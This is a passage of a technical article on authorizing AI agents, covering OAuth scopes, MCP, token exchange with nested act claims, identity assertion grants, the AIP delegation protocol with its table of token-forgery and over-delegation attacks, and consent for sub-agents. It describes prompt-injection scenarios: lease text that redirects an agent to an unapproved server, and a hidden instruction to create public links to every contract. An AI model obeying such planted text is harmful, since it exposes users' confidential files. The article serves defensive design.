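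Scopes:     files:read in /contracts
            files:write in /reports
Ends:       1 March 2027, unless the owner renews it
New access: refuse, stop the task and tell the owner
```

The owner has to be a person rather than a department, so that someone in particular is responsible for noticing unusual activity, such as the agent opening 9,000 files in one night. If the owner leaves the firm, the entry should lapse unless someone else takes responsibility for it. The end date stops access for agents that nobody uses any more.

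The fixed list of services prevents text in a lease from leading the agent to an unapproved server. The list includes the authorization server because an MCP server can change which authorization server it specifies. If `mcp.storage.example` one night sends the agent to `login.leases.example` instead of the listed authorization server, the agent should stop.

The storage company would have to enforce the two folder limits through rich authorization requests or its own settings. With these limits, planted text could corrupt the nightly report but couldn't change a lease.

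Refusing new access is the part most likely to conflict with the client's default behavior. If the MCP server requires `files:delete`, step-up authorization can't work because the renewals agent has no user to send to a browser. The agent also shouldn't follow MCP's fallback rule of requesting every listed scope. The authorization server must enforce the limit by rejecting any scope outside the registration, because a hidden instruction or a programming error could lead the agent to request more.

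Some tasks will therefore fail overnight for harmless reasons, such as a service renaming a scope. Okafor can update the entry the next day or, if the request is urgent, approve it from a phone. These failures are acceptable because a late report does less harm than an unapproved deletion.

### Handing part of a task to a second agent

While running the employee's overnight comparison, the assistant finds that twelve of the leases are in Portuguese and decides to hand them to another company's translation agent. The assistant's token has the scopes `files:read`, `files:write` and `links:create`.

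Giving the translation agent a copy of that token would be simplest, but the agent could then edit the leases or publish them on the web, and the storage company's log would attribute its actions to the assistant. *Token exchange*, a standard by Jones and colleagues (RFC 8693), avoids these problems.

1. The assistant sends the authorization server its own access token as the `subject_token`, which identifies the user. It also sends an `actor_token`, which identifies the translation agent, and requests only `files:read`.
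2. The authorization server checks both tokens, and whether its policy allows this agent to act for this user.
3. It issues a new token for the translation agent.
4. The assistant passes on the new token with the task, and the translation agent uses it to read the leases.

The new token could contain the following:

```
{
  "sub":   "user@firm.example",
  "aud":   "https://mcp.storage.example",
  "scope": "files:read",
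  "exp":   1788318600,
  "act":   {
    "sub": "translator",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

`sub` still identifies the user whose authority the agents exercise. The outer `act` claim identifies the agent acting now, and the inner `act` claim identifies the agent that delegated the work to it. If the authorization server sets this token to expire after ten minutes, the two agents compare as follows.

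| | Assistant | Translation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Yes | Yes |
| Change files | Yes | No |
| Create public links | Yes | No |
| Time left | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |

Suppose one of the Portuguese leases contains a hidden instruction to create a public link to every contract. If the translation agent follows it, the storage company returns a 403 error. The agent can still read all the user's files, because `files:read` isn't limited to the twelve leases, and its operator can keep a copy of whatever it reads.

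The protection also depends on the authorization server, because token exchange allows it to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. Inner `act` claims only record earlier actors. The resource server must base its decision on the user, the token's other top-level claims and the current actor, so it can't refuse a request merely because an untrusted agent appears earlier in the chain.

Narrowing the token does not limit access that the second agent already has. In the invoice example, a read-only token from the first agent would not have stopped the payment, because the finance agent paid with its own credential.

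### Two proposals for longer chains

Chains of agents often cross company boundaries, so no single authorization server can issue all the tokens. The identity assertion grant partly addresses this, but Parecki and colleagues forbid a client from reusing a grant at another authorization server further down the chain. Each further step needs either a new grant from an identity provider that the next service trusts or some other mechanism.

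The draft doesn't specify how to establish the second agent's identity. It lets a client submit an actor token and reserves a place for the `act` claim, but it doesn't define how the identity provider should check the token or fill in the claim. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could combine a valid user token with an unrelated actor token and get a grant that overstates the actor's authority. They leave these rules to later extensions.

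*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) instead describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses a token whose permissions each agent can narrow without contacting a server. In Prakash's example, a person asks an agent to research a topic.

1. The person's system signs the first block of the token. It allows search and email, sets a budget of 500 cents and a maximum depth of three delegations, and expires in 30 minutes.
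2. The first agent adds a block that names a specialist agent, allows only search and lowers the budget to 100 cents. It has to state a reason, here a query about climate policy, and it signs the block with its own key.
3. The specialist sends the whole token to a search server. The server checks every signature and the limits in every block.
4. The specialist adds a final block that records a hash of the result and a cost of three cents.

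If block *i* allows the set of operations *P*ᵢ, the agent at the end of the chain can perform only

*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ.

The second agent can't restore email by adding a block that allows it, because the intersection already excludes email. The budget is a weaker limit because it only caps each token, and the server doesn't track total spending. The first agent, which has 500 cents, could therefore give ten specialists 100 cents each, and every token would pass. Prakash leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents.

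Prakash tested the protocol against six kinds of attack, 100 attempts each, and compared it with ordinary signed tokens (JWTs) and with no signatures.

| Attack | AIP | Signed token | No signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the delegated scope | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeded |
| Present an expired token | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeded |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeded |
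| Alter a token | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeded |
| Delegate beyond the maximum depth | Stopped | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Delegate without giving a reason | Stopped | Succeeded | Succeeded |

AIP stopped all 600 attempts, but these were six tests repeated 100 times each, and a signature check should give the same answer every time. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that AIP introduced. An ordinary signed token failed those tests because it has no field for depth or reason. A malicious agent can also satisfy the rule requiring a reason by writing any text. The results show that the code enforces the protocol's rules, but they don't show that AIP is safer than a well-configured OAuth system. Prakash didn't make that comparison and lists it as future work.

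The performance results are more informative. In ten runs with a real language model, creating, narrowing and checking the tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%. Everything except the model ran on one machine, so the figures leave out real network delays, but they suggest that cryptography is unlikely to be the bottleneck in such a protocol.

OAuth's token exchange can record the original chain in nested `act` claims, so Prakash's further argument that it leaves no record is too strong. But an authorization server may omit those claims, and an agent can't narrow an OAuth token without asking a server for a new one.

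| | Identity assertion grant | Agent Identity Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the permission | The identity provider and the service's authorization server | Any agent in the chain, without a server |
| Whom the service has to trust | The identity provider it already uses for sign-in | Whoever signed the first block |
| How access ends early | The identity provider refuses new grants | Agents wait for the token to expire, usually within an hour |
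| Standing | A working draft with commercial users | A preprint by one researcher, with open-source code |

For AIP, the harder problem may be how the service comes to trust the first signer. A valid signature proves who signed the block, but the storage company also has to know that this signer is allowed to grant access to these files. With identity assertion grants, the storage company established that when it set up sign-in for the firm.

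Neither proposal is a finished standard. The draft by Parecki and colleagues belongs to the OAuth working group of the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. Version 04 dates from 21 May 2026 and was due to expire on 22 November. The broader specification it builds on was closer to completion, and the IETF (2026) set 11 May as the deadline for final comments. MCP's own extension is labelled stable, even though the grant format could still change. AIP has no comparable standing, and it protects only services that choose to check its tokens.

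### Whether the user's consent covers the second agent

One could argue that the user has already agreed to the translation agent, because she approved the assistant, gave it the contracts and asked for a comparison that required a translation. Similarly, a client who hires a lawyer expects the lawyer to use a clerk. The translation agent also received fewer permissions than the assistant, so it could do only what she had already allowed.

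The last point is true but covers only part of what consent requires. The narrower permissions and shorter access meet the permission and duration conditions, but the recipient and destination conditions aren't met. When she approved the assistant, the consent page named `assistant.example` as the program's home and the place where it would send her text, but now another company has her leases. Under per-client consent, her approval of (user, assistant) doesn't extend to (user, translator). The identity assertion grant follows the same principle, because an authorization server must reject the grant if a different client presents it.

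A lawyer answers for the mistakes of the clerk who works for her. The closest equivalent is an assistant that divides the 38 contracts among four copies of itself, all run by the same maker on the same servers. The user's consent can reasonably cover those copies if none of them gets wider permissions than the original assistant or keeps them longer. An outside translation company is a new recipient, so someone has to approve it. The administrator can do that for the employer's contracts, but only the user can do it for her personal files.

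Asking the user to approve every helper separately would bring back the fatigue that makes prompts unreliable. If the assistant called on ten outside agents in a night, the user would wake up to a blocked task and ten requests. It is better to have the user approve a short list of helpers along with the original connection, such as "may send documents to Translator, run by translator.example, for reading only", and to refuse all others. AIP's depth limit doesn't control which agents are used, so a limit of three could still allow three unknown agents, but AIP's rules can also restrict delegation to trusted domains. Token exchange has a claim called `may_act`, which names a party that may act for the user. An authorization server that checks this claim can refuse an agent it doesn't name, such as a translation agent that the assistant found on the web that night.
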